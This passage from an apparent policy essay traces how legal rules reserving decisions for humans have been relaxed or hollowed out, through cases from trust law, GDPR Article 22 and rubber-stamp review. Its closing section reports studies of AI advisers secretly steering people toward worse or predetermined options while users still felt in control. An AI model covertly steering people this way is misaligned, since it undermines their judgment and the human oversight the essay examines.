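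Several scholars look instead at who actually makes the choices. Carnat, in *Automation as Delegation of Power*, builds on law professor Danielle Citron's 2008 argument that using automated systems can amount to delegating rule-making power. A programmer who turns a vague rule into code has to decide what it means, and that reading then applies to everyone. One of Citron's examples was Colorado's benefits system, where programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules. Langer (2024), in *Decision-making power and responsibility in an automated administration*, identifies two recipients of the power, the software company and the algorithm. Separating them lets a court apply existing rules on private bodies to the company without first deciding what kind of thing an algorithm is.

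*Law and Empathy in the Automated State* takes the opposing view that most existing administrative law can already accommodate automation, because agencies have long relied on machines and administrative law has always aimed for neutral application of the legislature's rules. This argument is persuasive for the income limit, where the program only does arithmetic, but less persuasive for "reasonable efforts to find work", where somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable.

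Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, treats a capable AI much as administrative law treats an expert agency that knows more than its supervisors. He suggests delegating for limited purposes, requiring the system to give reasons, and making some subjects non-delegable. He is writing about the regulation of AI itself, where he thinks an accountable human might still have to accept or reject a risk threshold that an AI proposed. The comparison has a weakness when applied to benefit refusals, because courts can hold an agency to the reasons it gives, but the reasons and quotations in the Ramat Gan letter were made up.

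*Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (Dorfman and Harel, 2024) argues that an algorithm's decisions cannot count as decisions made in the name of the public, however good the software is. This affects whether the state may legitimately replace officials with algorithms. If this is right, a drafted refusal becomes a public decision only if the welfare officer actually decides to refuse.

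## When have rules against delegation been relaxed, and why?

Most rules against delegation rank below a constitution, so lawmakers or officials can relax them fairly easily. They have done so for trustees who invest other people's money, company boards in Delaware, British ministers and, in a small trial, doctors in Utah. American federal agencies have kept their rule, but contractors now do much of the work leading up to the decisions it covers.

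### Trustees and the stock market

A trustee looks after property for the benefit of other people. American law long required trustees to do this work themselves, except for tasks they couldn't reasonably be expected to do, such as painting a house. The 1959 edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of American law, stated flatly that a trustee could not delegate the choice of investments.

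*Reversing the Nondelegation Rule of Trust-Investment Law* (Langbein, 1994) explains why lawyers gave up on this rule. Trusts used to hold mainly family land, and the trustee had little to do because the family lived on the estate and ran it. By the late twentieth century, trusts typically held shares and bonds. Langbein sees no more reason to expect an ordinary person serving as trustee to be able to manage a portfolio than to perform stomach surgery.

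Trustees therefore hired advisers. The old rule allowed this as long as the trustee judged the advice independently, but many trustees routinely approved whatever the adviser recommended. Langbein regards this as effectively delegation. The trust could also end up paying twice, once for the adviser and once for the trustee's nominal decision, although the rule was partly meant to prevent double charges. When an investment went wrong, the parties argued about whether the trustee had exercised independent judgment. Langbein thinks they should have argued about whether the trustee had chosen and supervised the adviser carefully.

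Lawmakers reversed the rule in stages. A 1964 model statute let trustees act on professional advice without investigating it themselves, but only sixteen states adopted it. A 1972 model statute let charities delegate investment, and Congress did the same for pension plans in 1974. The *Restatement* allowed trustees to delegate in 1992, as did the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model statute for trusts in general, in 1994. More than forty states have enacted the 1994 Act.

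Under the Act, a trustee may delegate investment but must take care in choosing the agent, setting the terms and reviewing the agent's work. Alaska's version requires "care, skill and caution". A trustee who meets this standard is not liable for the agent's mistakes, and the agent owes a duty of care to the trust. Trustees still may not hand over the whole trust, and anyone who sets up a trust can forbid its trustees to delegate investment.

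Langbein led the drafting of the 1994 Act, so he was defending his own reform, but he doesn't exaggerate its effect. Well-drafted trusts had long permitted delegation, and he presents the change as a gain in candour as much as in substance.

The welfare officer who approves nearly every refusal the software drafts is in much the same position as the old trustee. A legislature could follow trust law by letting the program decide and making the agency responsible for choosing, instructing and auditing it. That would be more honest than having an officer sign refusals unread, but the decision would no longer be reserved for a person. Delegation was acceptable in trust law because the aim is to have the money looked after well, and a specialist usually does that better. If the reason for having a welfare officer is that a person should answer for cutting off someone's income, careful auditing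 does not replace the officer.

### Contractors who prepare the government's decisions

US federal agencies may not contract out "inherently governmental" functions. A 1998 statute defines these as functions so closely related to the public interest that government employees must perform them. Subpart 7.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, has long listed examples such as commanding troops, setting agency policy and awarding contracts.

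The subpart also lists related work that agencies may buy, including help with preparing budgets, developing regulations and evaluating bids. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy's Policy Letter 11-01, issued in 2011, calls such functions "closely associated" with inherently governmental ones. A contractor may therefore write the analysis behind a regulation, as long as an official decides what the regulation will say.

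Federal contract spending more than doubled between 2001 and 2008, to over $500 billion a year, and the workforce that managed the contracts did not keep pace. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 117 descriptions of work that the Department of Homeland Security had bought and found that more than half included services that closely supported inherently governmental functions. The department's officials generally had not assessed the risk that contractors' judgments were influencing its own.

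The auditors found a similar dependence at an Army contracting centre in 2008, where contractors made up 42 percent of the specialists who helped prepare and manage the government's contracts. The centre had struggled to hire and keep staff, and the contractors cost up to 27 percent more than the Army's own specialists. The auditors documented that contractors had the opportunity to influence decisions and that no one had done much to check it, but neither audit established how many decisions would have come out differently without them.

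The 2011 policy letter tightened the rule in response. Under the letter, an official's formal authority is not enough if a contractor's involvement is so extensive, or its draft so close to the finished product, that the official has no real decision left to make. Agencies must also assign enough qualified employees to oversee closely associated work. This standard is more demanding than the one in *Consumers' Research*, where the US Supreme Court did not consider it relevant how freely the commission gave its approval. But it is executive policy, which a later administration can withdraw without asking Congress.

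The contracting rule distinguishes government employees from contractors, so it does not clearly cover a program that an agency runs itself. Separate guidance, issued by the Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must provide suitable human oversight of these systems where practicable. An agency's chief AI officer can waive this requirement for a particular use, for instance if it would unacceptably impede critical operations. The guidance regulates how people supervise the software but doesn't reserve a list of decisions for employees.

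### Internment and the minister's personal decision

The Carltona principle lets British officials use a minister's powers. It comes from a 1943 case in which a factory owner objected that a civil servant, rather than the minister, had requisitioned the factory. The judges rejected the objection because ministers have far too many functions to attend to each one personally.

In *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020), the UK Supreme Court considered whether ministers' workload justified delegating internment decisions. The 1972 rules let a junior minister sign a detention order, but only where "it appears to the Secretary of State" that someone was involved in terrorism. An earlier court had allowed junior ministers to set minimum terms for life prisoners, partly because of the number of cases, which reached 274 in 1990. Nobody produced evidence of a comparable workload for internment, and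 Merlyn Rees, who became Secretary of State in March 1974, had considered every order personally. The judges also gave weight to the seriousness of detention, but they found the wording of the rules clear enough by itself to require the Secretary of State's personal decision.

The ruling alarmed people who had no particular interest in internment. Policy Exchange, a think tank that campaigned for new legislation, argued in *Reversing the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams* that the judgment put the Carltona principle in doubt across government. Lord Faulks and Lord Godson, members of the House of Lords, proposed amending a bill on Northern Ireland's past. Provisions to this effect became sections 46 and 47 of the UK Parliament's *Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023*. These sections treat junior ministers as having always had the power to make the orders, and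 they bar compensation for former internees. The campaigners did not seek to restore Adams's convictions.

Parliament wanted to avoid paying compensation and to protect the way departments ordinarily operate. The change did not relieve any minister of work, because internment had ended in 1975. According to Policy Exchange's *Misjudging Parliament's reversal of the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams* (2025), Parliament adopted the two sections unanimously.

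Northern Ireland's High Court declared both sections incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights in February 2024. Such a declaration leaves a statute in force but puts pressure on Parliament to change it. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 dropped its predecessor's appeal. After Policy Exchange objected in January 2025 that former internees could now receive compensation, ministers reversed their position. Policy Exchange's *Legislating about Gerry Adams and Carltona* counts seven statements in which ministers promised to prevent payments to Adams and restore the Carltona principle.

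They found this hard to do lawfully. In May 2025 the Northern Ireland Secretary, Hilary Benn, told the Commons that the government was still exploring how to do it (Hansard, *Interim Custody Orders*). The order Benn brought to the House in January 2026 dealt with other parts of the 2023 Act, on immunity from prosecution and civil claims. He described it as a first step, with wider reforms to follow in a separate bill (Hansard, *Northern Ireland Troubles*, 2026).

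### Delaware's boards and their founders

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose corporation law puts a company's business under the direction of its board. The law allows exceptions made in the statute or in the company's charter, its founding document. In 2014 the investment bank Moelis & Company signed a contract with its founder, Ken Moelis, that required the board to get his approval before taking a wide range of actions. A pension fund that held shares in the bank challenged the contract in 2023.

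The Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, ruled for the fund in February 2024. According to the law firm Potter Anderson, the court found the approval requirements so "all-encompassing" that they reduced the board to an advisory body. The ruling is unusually relevant to gradual erosion because the court considered the requirements' combined effect. A board that needs the founder's consent for one kind of transaction can still run the company, but it no longer does once it needs consent for nearly everything.

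Law firms had been writing such contracts for years, and they wanted the legislature to approve them. More than 50 law professors urged legislators to let the state's Supreme Court consider the matter first, according to Delaware Call's *Senate Judiciary ignores objections to corporate law amendments* (2024). Some members of the House complained that the House was rushing a complicated bill through in the last days of the session. Governor John Carney signed the bill on 17 July, less than five months after the ruling.

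Delaware's constitution requires two-thirds of all the members of each house to change the corporation law, so the board's powers were entrenched by Gilbert's relative standard. The requirement did not affect the outcome, because both houses exceeded it. LegiPlex's *Delaware Senate Bill SB313* (2024) records 20 votes in favour in the Senate, with one member absent, and a House vote of 34 to 7.

The new law lets a company promise a shareholder that it will not act without that shareholder's consent. It also applies to older contracts, but the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* exempts lawsuits that were pending or complete on 1 August 2024. Directors still owe duties of loyalty and care, and the older restrictions still apply when a board delegates its authority to an officer or agent. A company can also use its charter to prohibit these shareholder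 contracts, according to the official summary of the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 313* (2024).

Because the *Moelis* suit was already pending, it continued under the old law. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling without deciding whether the contract had taken too much power from the board. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains that the bank could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter. The contract was therefore open to challenge but not automatically void, and the fund had waited too long by suing nine years after the bank disclosed it. The judges rejected the fund's argument that the wrong continued for as long as the contract did.

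Such a time limit could make gradual erosion harder to stop, because the deadline for challenging the original arrangement may pass before the combined effect is obvious. Welfare applicants would be in a better position than the pension fund, since each refusal is a new decision that somebody can contest. Adams could also still appeal despite the delay. He learned only in 2009 that a government lawyer had doubts about the orders in 1974, and a judge gave him extra time.

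Delaware's lawmakers had commercial reasons to hurry. The state earns a large share of its revenue from incorporations, and some companies were threatening to leave. Critics called the law a bailout for private equity firms, which often use such contracts to control companies.

### An AI that prescribes acne treatment

On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, it can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

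Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Those renewals continue a treatment that a clinician once chose, whereas Nolla's system chooses the treatment itself. Successive exceptions like these can gradually weaken a rule that reserves a decision for humans, although each step so far has been public and fairly cautious about the drugs involved.

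If the system makes one serious mistake for every 100 patients, and physicians notice every mistake, the first 500 cases will almost certainly reveal the problem. If it makes one for every 1,000, there is about a 61 percent chance that the first 500 cases contain none (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61). After that, the chance of finding a rare fault depends on the size of the weekly sample. This schedule may be good enough for acne creams, but it would be much less reassuring for a drug that can kill.

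The pressure to relax the rule here probably comes from access and cost, since acne is very common and a doctor's time is expensive. The case for the pilot is that choosing an acne cream is routine enough not to need a doctor. Doctors are still able to make that choice, unlike the many trustees who lacked the ability to manage a portfolio.

### What pushed the rules aside

Lack of expertise explains the change in trust law well, but it doesn't explain the other changes nearly as well. Nobody defended the Moelis contract by arguing that directors could not understand banking, and junior ministers knew no more about terrorism than the Secretary of State did.

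Workload was a more common argument, and one that a court can test. The evidence in *Adams* did not support it. The argument would be much stronger for the welfare agency whose ten officers face 10,000 files a day, but the agency could also strengthen it by choosing not to hire more staff. Federal agencies that were short of staff kept the final decision for officials but contracted out more and more of the work leading up to it.

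Cost affected these cases in different ways. Trusts paid more under the old rule, the Army paid more to work around its staff shortage, and the British government was worried about compensation. If software becomes much cheaper than an officer, the pressure to delegate a welfare decision reserved for humans will be simpler and probably greater than in any of these cases.

In three of the cases, people had stopped following the strict rule well before lawmakers relaxed it. Trustees were already deferring to advisers, Delaware companies had signed the contracts, and a junior minister had signed Adams's detention order half a century before the 2023 Act. By then, relaxing the rule looked like updating the law to match practice, and the people who relied on that practice were well organised. The Ford Foundation led the campaign to let charities delegate, and corporate lawyers wanted their clients'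 contracts to stand. Trust beneficiaries and small shareholders are much harder to organise. What Levinson and Sachs call functional entrenchment can work against a rule reserving a decision once enough people depend on ways around the rule.

No constitution guaranteed the content of any of the rules. Delaware's two-thirds requirement came closest, and the bill easily met it. The human rights convention obstructed the British reversal but did not cancel it, and no other higher law was an obstacle.

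Lawyers widely regard the trust reform as an improvement, and few would want ministers to sign every routine order. Good evidence also supports letting trained nurses and pharmacists prescribe. A 2016 Cochrane review of 46 studies found that their patients did about as well as doctors' patients on measures such as blood pressure. The Delaware law and the 2023 Act remain contested, and the government's own auditors criticised the heavy use of contractors. Utah's pilot is too new to judge. Investment managers, nurses and pharmacists are qualified people who can be sued or lose their licences, so their record only partly supports handing the same decisions to software.

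## What has happened to laws against automated decisions since 1978?

Legislators have also restricted automated decisions directly. France passed the first well-known rule of this kind, and the EU, Britain and Brazil adopted versions of it. Lawmakers in all four places have since changed their rules or tried to, under five different amendment procedures.

### France: one ban for judges, another for officials

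In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a French government plan to link the state's files on citizens through a single identity number. The outcry led to the data protection act of January 1978. Article 2 prohibited any court decision that involved assessing human behaviour from having a computer-generated profile of the person "as its basis". It prohibited administrative and private decisions of that kind only if such a profile was the "sole basis".

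A judge therefore could not base a decision on a profile at all, while an official or a bank could use one as long as something else also supported the decision. Neither prohibition covered a program that only did arithmetic. In the welfare example, Article 2 would not have covered checking an income against a limit, but it would probably have covered judging whether somebody had made reasonable efforts to find work.

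Parliament rewrote the article in 2004 to match an EU directive. The new text extended the second prohibition to every decision with legal effects that software reached alone by profiling a person. Under the same text, however, certain decisions "are not regarded as" solely automated, including decisions about a contract if the person had been able to comment. A bank could therefore let software refuse a loan without any employee taking part, as long as it invited the applicant to comment.

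The bigger change came in 2018, when the French parliament allowed officials to issue individual decisions based solely on automated processing. The two chambers could not agree on the bill, so the National Assembly made the final decision. Some French authorities were already letting software decide. In 2017 the data protection regulator, the CNIL, had found the higher education ministry in breach of the law because an algorithm alone allocated places on some university courses.

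The permission has conditions. A decision is void unless it states that an algorithm produced it. The authority must be able to explain in detail how the program handled the person's case and may not use sensitive data such as health or religion. Software alone may not decide an administrative appeal.

A group of senators referred the bill to the Constitutional Council, which listed these safeguards and upheld this part of the bill in June 2018 (decision 2018-765 DC). Because the statute requires authorities to keep control of their programs, the Council concluded that officials may not rely solely on a self-learning program they do not control.

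The Council derived this limit from a duty in the statute. If parliament repealed that duty, the Council would then have to decide whether the constitution itself requires the limit. The limit also fits current software poorly. A language model whose parameters are fixed after training doesn't revise its own rules while in use, but an authority would still find it hard to explain the model's decisions in the detail the statute requires.

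The prohibition for judges has survived since 1978 almost word for word, although Parliament could have changed it by the same simple majority it used for officials. The difference is probably due to demand rather than the amendment procedure. Agencies issue decisions by the million and had already begun to automate them, while few people were asking for software to judge human behaviour in court.

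### A European right, with exceptions

The EU's 1995 data protection directive turned the French idea into a right. Under Article 15, everyone had "the right not to be subject to a decision" with legal or other significant effects if it was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate things like their creditworthiness or performance at work. The directive left out the stricter French rule for judges. Member states had to allow automated decisions about contracts, provided the person got what they had asked for or had some safeguard, such as a chance to comment. They also had to allow automated decisions authorised by a law that included safeguards.

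Lawyers argued for years about whether a "right" of this kind banned automated decisions or only let people object to them. Britain chose the weaker reading in its 1998 act, which entitled people to write to a company and require it not to make decisions about them by computer alone, so people who never wrote had less protection.

In May 2018 Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive's rule, keeping its opening words but strengthening much of the rest. It covers any solely automated decision with significant effects, whether or not the software evaluates the person. The contract exception now applies only if the decision is "necessary" for the contract. A new exception allows automated decisions with the person's explicit consent. Under either exception, the person can demand human intervention. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to 4 percent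 of their worldwide turnover. Because the GDPR is a regulation, it applies directly, and national parliaments no longer write their own version of the right. They can still authorise automated decisions by law, as France did.

The Court of Justice then read the rule broadly. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA to explain her score, and the dispute reached the court. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. They reasoned that otherwise the agency would escape the rule because it doesn't decide on the loan, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. They also called Article 22 a prohibition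 in principle, which applies even if nobody objects.

The SCHUFA ruling strengthened a rule by reinterpreting it without changing its text, whereas reinterpretation had weakened Germany's eternity clause. The ruling also covers some cases in which a human signs the final decision. The judges did not say how much reliance it takes before a lender "draws strongly" on a score, so later courts could narrow the ruling.

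### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decisions about drivers (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

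The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports that only one GDPR fine has been larger, a €1.2 billion penalty on Meta for sending data to the United States. Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed. No court has yet given a final judgment.

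A penalty of this size gives companies a strong reason to put a person into the process. Uber says its current policies include human review and that software alone no longer deactivates accounts permanently. The authority had found the decisions fully automated, which is the easiest kind of breach to prove. Once a company adds a reviewer, the question becomes what the reviewer actually does. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered that question in April 2023, in a separate case brought by drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud, and found the human contribution little more than symbolic.

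### Rewriting Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. The new text dropped the right not to be subject to automated decisions. Instead, a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the three cases that are exceptions to that right today.

Banning something except in three cases is logically the same as allowing it only in those cases, and the Commission presented the new wording as a matter of legal certainty. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that the Commission was moving away from a general ban. The objection has some force because courts usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. Without the prohibition, companies could argue for a broader reading of the three cases.

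The proposal also made a more important change, to the contract exception. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". A regulator can now argue that a lender with enough staff to read every application doesn't need to let software decide alone. The new words would remove that argument. Under the accompanying recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation, companies would have been expected to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective *automated* solutions, but not to compare them with a human decision.

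Governments in the Council of the EU first reacted by leaving Article 22 alone. The *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, dated 20 February 2026, deleted the proposed change. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* and urged governments to reject any attempt to reopen the issue.

Three months later, in May, the Council of the EU (2026) circulated a draft that brought the change back in a different form. The draft gave critics back the familiar words "shall have the right not to be subject to", but its recital still stated that a company may automate a contract decision even if a human could make it. This kept most of what the Commission wanted from the exception. Similarly, in June Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) found that what was left of several dropped GDPR reforms elsewhere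 in the package had mostly moved into recitals and regulators' guidance, which attract less attention than the articles.

The governments agreed their negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and Germany had wanted the package's effects assessed first (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The text is 179 pages long (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Public debate concentrated on cookie banners and on training AI with personal data. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) also covers the definition of personal data and the reporting of cyber incidents, but it does not cover Article 22, so it is unclear how much of May's wording the governments kept.

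The European Parliament had not settled its own position by early December. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that its two lead negotiators were working through more than 1,500 amendments and disagreed about the aim. The social democrat Marina Kaljurand ruled out compromises on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla wanted real deregulation. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can start talks with the Council only after that. Until they agree, Article 22 applies as the EU adopted it in 2016.

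### Britain: allowed unless the data are sensitive

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in domestic law when it left the EU. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* later replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Ministers brought them into force on 5 February 2026 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026*.

The old rule prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects unless one of three exceptions applied. Article 22B now keeps a prohibition mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin or religion. For other data, an organisation may automate the decision on almost any lawful ground, but Article 22C requires it to tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. A British welfare agency could therefore refuse a claim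 because of the applicant's income without involving a human until the applicant complains. Automating a refusal of disability benefit would be harder, because that decision usually depends on health data.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This helps against rubber-stamping, since a signature alone should not count as meaningful involvement. However, the Act gives little guidance on what "meaningful" requires, beyond requiring organisations to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

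Under Article 22D, a minister can make regulations providing that there "is, or is not, to be taken to be" meaningful human involvement in cases the regulations describe. A minister could require reviewers to open the file and spend a minimum time on it for their involvement to count as meaningful, or could declare that approving a batch of 500 refusals after reading a summary is enough. The second choice would take those refusals outside the rules on automated decisions, including the right to human intervention, without amending the text of the Act.

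Both houses of Parliament must approve such regulations, but they can only accept or reject the minister's text. The Commons last rejected a statutory instrument in 1979. The minister may add to the safeguards in Article 22C but not amend the article. The minister has more power over the rules for the police, because those regulations may rewrite the statutory definition.

Such a power has a reasonable purpose, since Parliament cannot pass a new Act whenever software changes, and companies want to know what counts as compliance. But it lets the British government draft its own definition of human involvement, whereas in most countries a government that wants to change the definition has to persuade a court or the legislature.

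The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. The rule therefore doesn't apply if an officer could have intervened, even if that officer never looked at the decision.

### Brazil: the reviewer disappears

Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law of August 2018 let people request a review "by a natural person" of any solely automated decision that affected their interests, including decisions about their credit or professional profile. The law never prohibited automated decisions.

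President Michel Temer removed the phrase that December by provisional measure, a decree that takes effect immediately as law but lapses unless Congress approves it within a few months. When Congress voted on the measure, it added a paragraph again requiring a natural person to carry out the review, and it let the new data protection authority take account of a company's size and the volume of data it handled.

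In July 2019 Temer's successor, Jair Bolsonaro, signed the bill but vetoed several provisions, including that paragraph. He said that requiring human review of every automated decision would make many start-ups' business models unworkable and disrupt credit-risk analysis, affecting lending and even inflation. The concern about cost was real, but he treated the requirement as universal, although Congress had let the authority adjust it for small firms. Congress did not reach the absolute majority in both houses needed to override the veto.

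Brazilians can still request a review, but the law no longer specifies who or what must carry it out, so a company can argue that a second program is enough. Congress voted twice to require a human reviewer, but the requirement was removed before the law took effect in September 2020, so it never applied.

In 2022 Brazil added data protection to the fundamental rights in its constitution, which also has an eternity clause protecting individual rights. The amendment entrenched a general right to data protection and doesn't mention automated decisions. Brazil had already removed the specific right to a human reviewer by then, though someone could ask the courts to find that right in the amendment.

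### What each procedure demanded, and what survived

| Procedure | What a change requires | What has survived |
|---|---|---|
| French statute | A majority in parliament, where the National Assembly can overrule the Senate; the Constitutional Council may review the bill | The ban for judges; officials may automate decisions under conditions |
| EU legislation | A Commission proposal, a qualified majority of governments and a majority in Parliament | All of Article 22, while negotiations continue |
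| British statute | A majority in Parliament | A prohibition for sensitive data; otherwise mainly rights after the decision |
| British regulations | A minister's text, which both houses accept or reject | "Meaningful human involvement", with a meaning the minister can set |
| Brazilian decree and veto | The president's signature, unless Congress lets the decree lapse or overrides the veto | A right to review, with no guarantee of a human |

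The protections that took the most agreement to change have lasted best so far. Brazil's president removed the requirement for a human reviewer almost alone, while the EU's 27 governments and Parliament have not yet changed the text of Article 22. Brazil's procedure also favoured removal, because Congress needed larger majorities to restore the requirement than the president had needed to remove it.

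Two comparisons suggest that procedure alone doesn't explain which rules lasted. In France, the same simple majority could have removed either of the 1978 prohibitions, but only the one for officials was loosened. In the EU, the Commission proposed the delay to the AI Act in the same month as the new Article 22, and both needed the same votes. The delay became law in about eight months. Unlike the data package, which contained the new Article 22, the AI package had an August 2026 deadline that gave everyone a reason to hurry.

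The cases in the table are also not independent, so they are far from a clean experiment. France rewrote its law in 2004 and 2018 largely because the EU had acted, Britain inherited its rule from the EU, and Brazil's drafters could consult the GDPR. British ministers could not ignore the EU either, since companies on both sides rely on the European Commission's finding that UK data protection is adequate. The Commission renewed that finding in December 2025, after Parliament had passed the new articles.

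The countries also started with different levels of protection. Brazil's original right to a review after the decision was closer to what Britain has now than to the French prohibition of 1978. Political pressure differed too. Britain changed its law after leaving the EU, under governments that wanted lighter regulation than their neighbours, while nobody seriously tried to rewrite the European rule until 2025. A rule can look well protected because nobody with power has yet wanted to change it. Governments also choose how to change a law, and one that wants a quick change will use a decree if it can.

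Finally, the table compares the wording of laws, and a law can remain in force without protecting many people. The EU left Article 15 of the 1995 directive unchanged for more than two decades, but regulators and courts hardly ever applied it.

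## How does a human decision become a formality while the law stays the same?

A law that reserves a decision for a person can keep its wording, and courts can keep reading it the same way, while that person gradually stops deciding anything. In the invented welfare agency, officers stopped deciding because the caseload grew until they had 29 seconds per file. Real reviewers stop deciding for other reasons too, sometimes without any AI involved.

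### Three minutes per warrant

American police usually need a judge's warrant to search a home. The requirement comes from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, so it is about as well entrenched as a rule can be. An officer submits a sworn statement of the evidence, and the judge decides whether it shows probable cause.

In *Unwarranted Warrants?*, de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) analysed 33,465 warrant applications that police in Utah filed electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. The system recorded when a judge opened and ruled on each application. Judges approved more than 93 percent of applications at the first attempt and 98 percent in the end. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less.

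The approval rate proves little by itself. Police may apply only when their evidence is strong, and Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, notes that the figure leaves out applications that police withdrew before a judge could review them. The review times are stronger evidence. De Figueiredo and colleagues compared them with the length and complexity of the statements and concluded that judges had skimmed or only partly read at least half of the warrants they approved.

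When The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) examined a smaller set of fast approvals, court officials had already offered innocent explanations. They said a judge may have read an earlier version of the same application, or several applications from one investigation may repeat the same facts. De Figueiredo and colleagues allowed for both possibilities and got much the same result. They also read a random sample of approved warrants and found some that were unconstitutionally vague and others with important errors the judge had missed. The Utah judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the article contained inaccuracies and that its methods were flawed.

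These judges may not have become less careful over time. In a 1985 study, researchers watched 84 warrant reviews in other American cities and measured a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds. Warrant review may have been this quick for decades, under a constitutional rule that nobody amended.

### Rising volume

In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program flagged claims where the treatment did not match the diagnosis on Cigna's list, and doctors signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. Many states required a doctor to review such claims, and on paper a doctor had reviewed these.

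Cigna replied that the program was a simple sorting tool that sped up payment, and that it denied nobody care because the review came after treatment. Patients whose claims were denied were then billed for the treatment. A congressional committee asked the company for documents, and patients sued in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of their case proceed. California's SB 1120, the health insurance law that reserves such decisions for clinicians, passed in 2024 after this and similar reports.

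### Trusting the machine

More time doesn't help much if the reviewer trusts the machine too readily. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites a review in which wrong machine advice raised incorrect human decisions by about a quarter. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which one group had to approve an AI agent's actions as it worked. When asked about actions that went beyond what the agent should have been doing, participants approved 96 of 238, or 40 percent.

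Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues tested the effect of deliberately bad AI advice. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. These advisers raised the odds that people preferred that option by roughly five to eight times, yet at least three-quarters of their users called them helpful. The advisers ran on GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current models.

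But people don't always defer. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), several hundred people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with a person, and neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found the opposite of automation bias in an experiment with 227 radiologists, who gave the software's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment.

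Radiologists can weigh the software's output against their long training, and most people have some idea of how generous they want to be. But a welfare officer opening an unfamiliar file may have no view of the case until the program provides one.

### Choosing what the reviewer sees

In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a trial of how an AI agent influences undecided professionals. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 analysts to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative with the help of a Claude agent. The analysts had to make four choices of method, each with two defensible answers, and then recommend whether to expand the service or end it. One choice was whether to measure a farm's yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026).

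For every choice, a coin flip secretly determined which answer the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly and could not falsify data. The analysts chose the agent's answer on 86 percent of the choices of method, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Afterwards, more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent at all.

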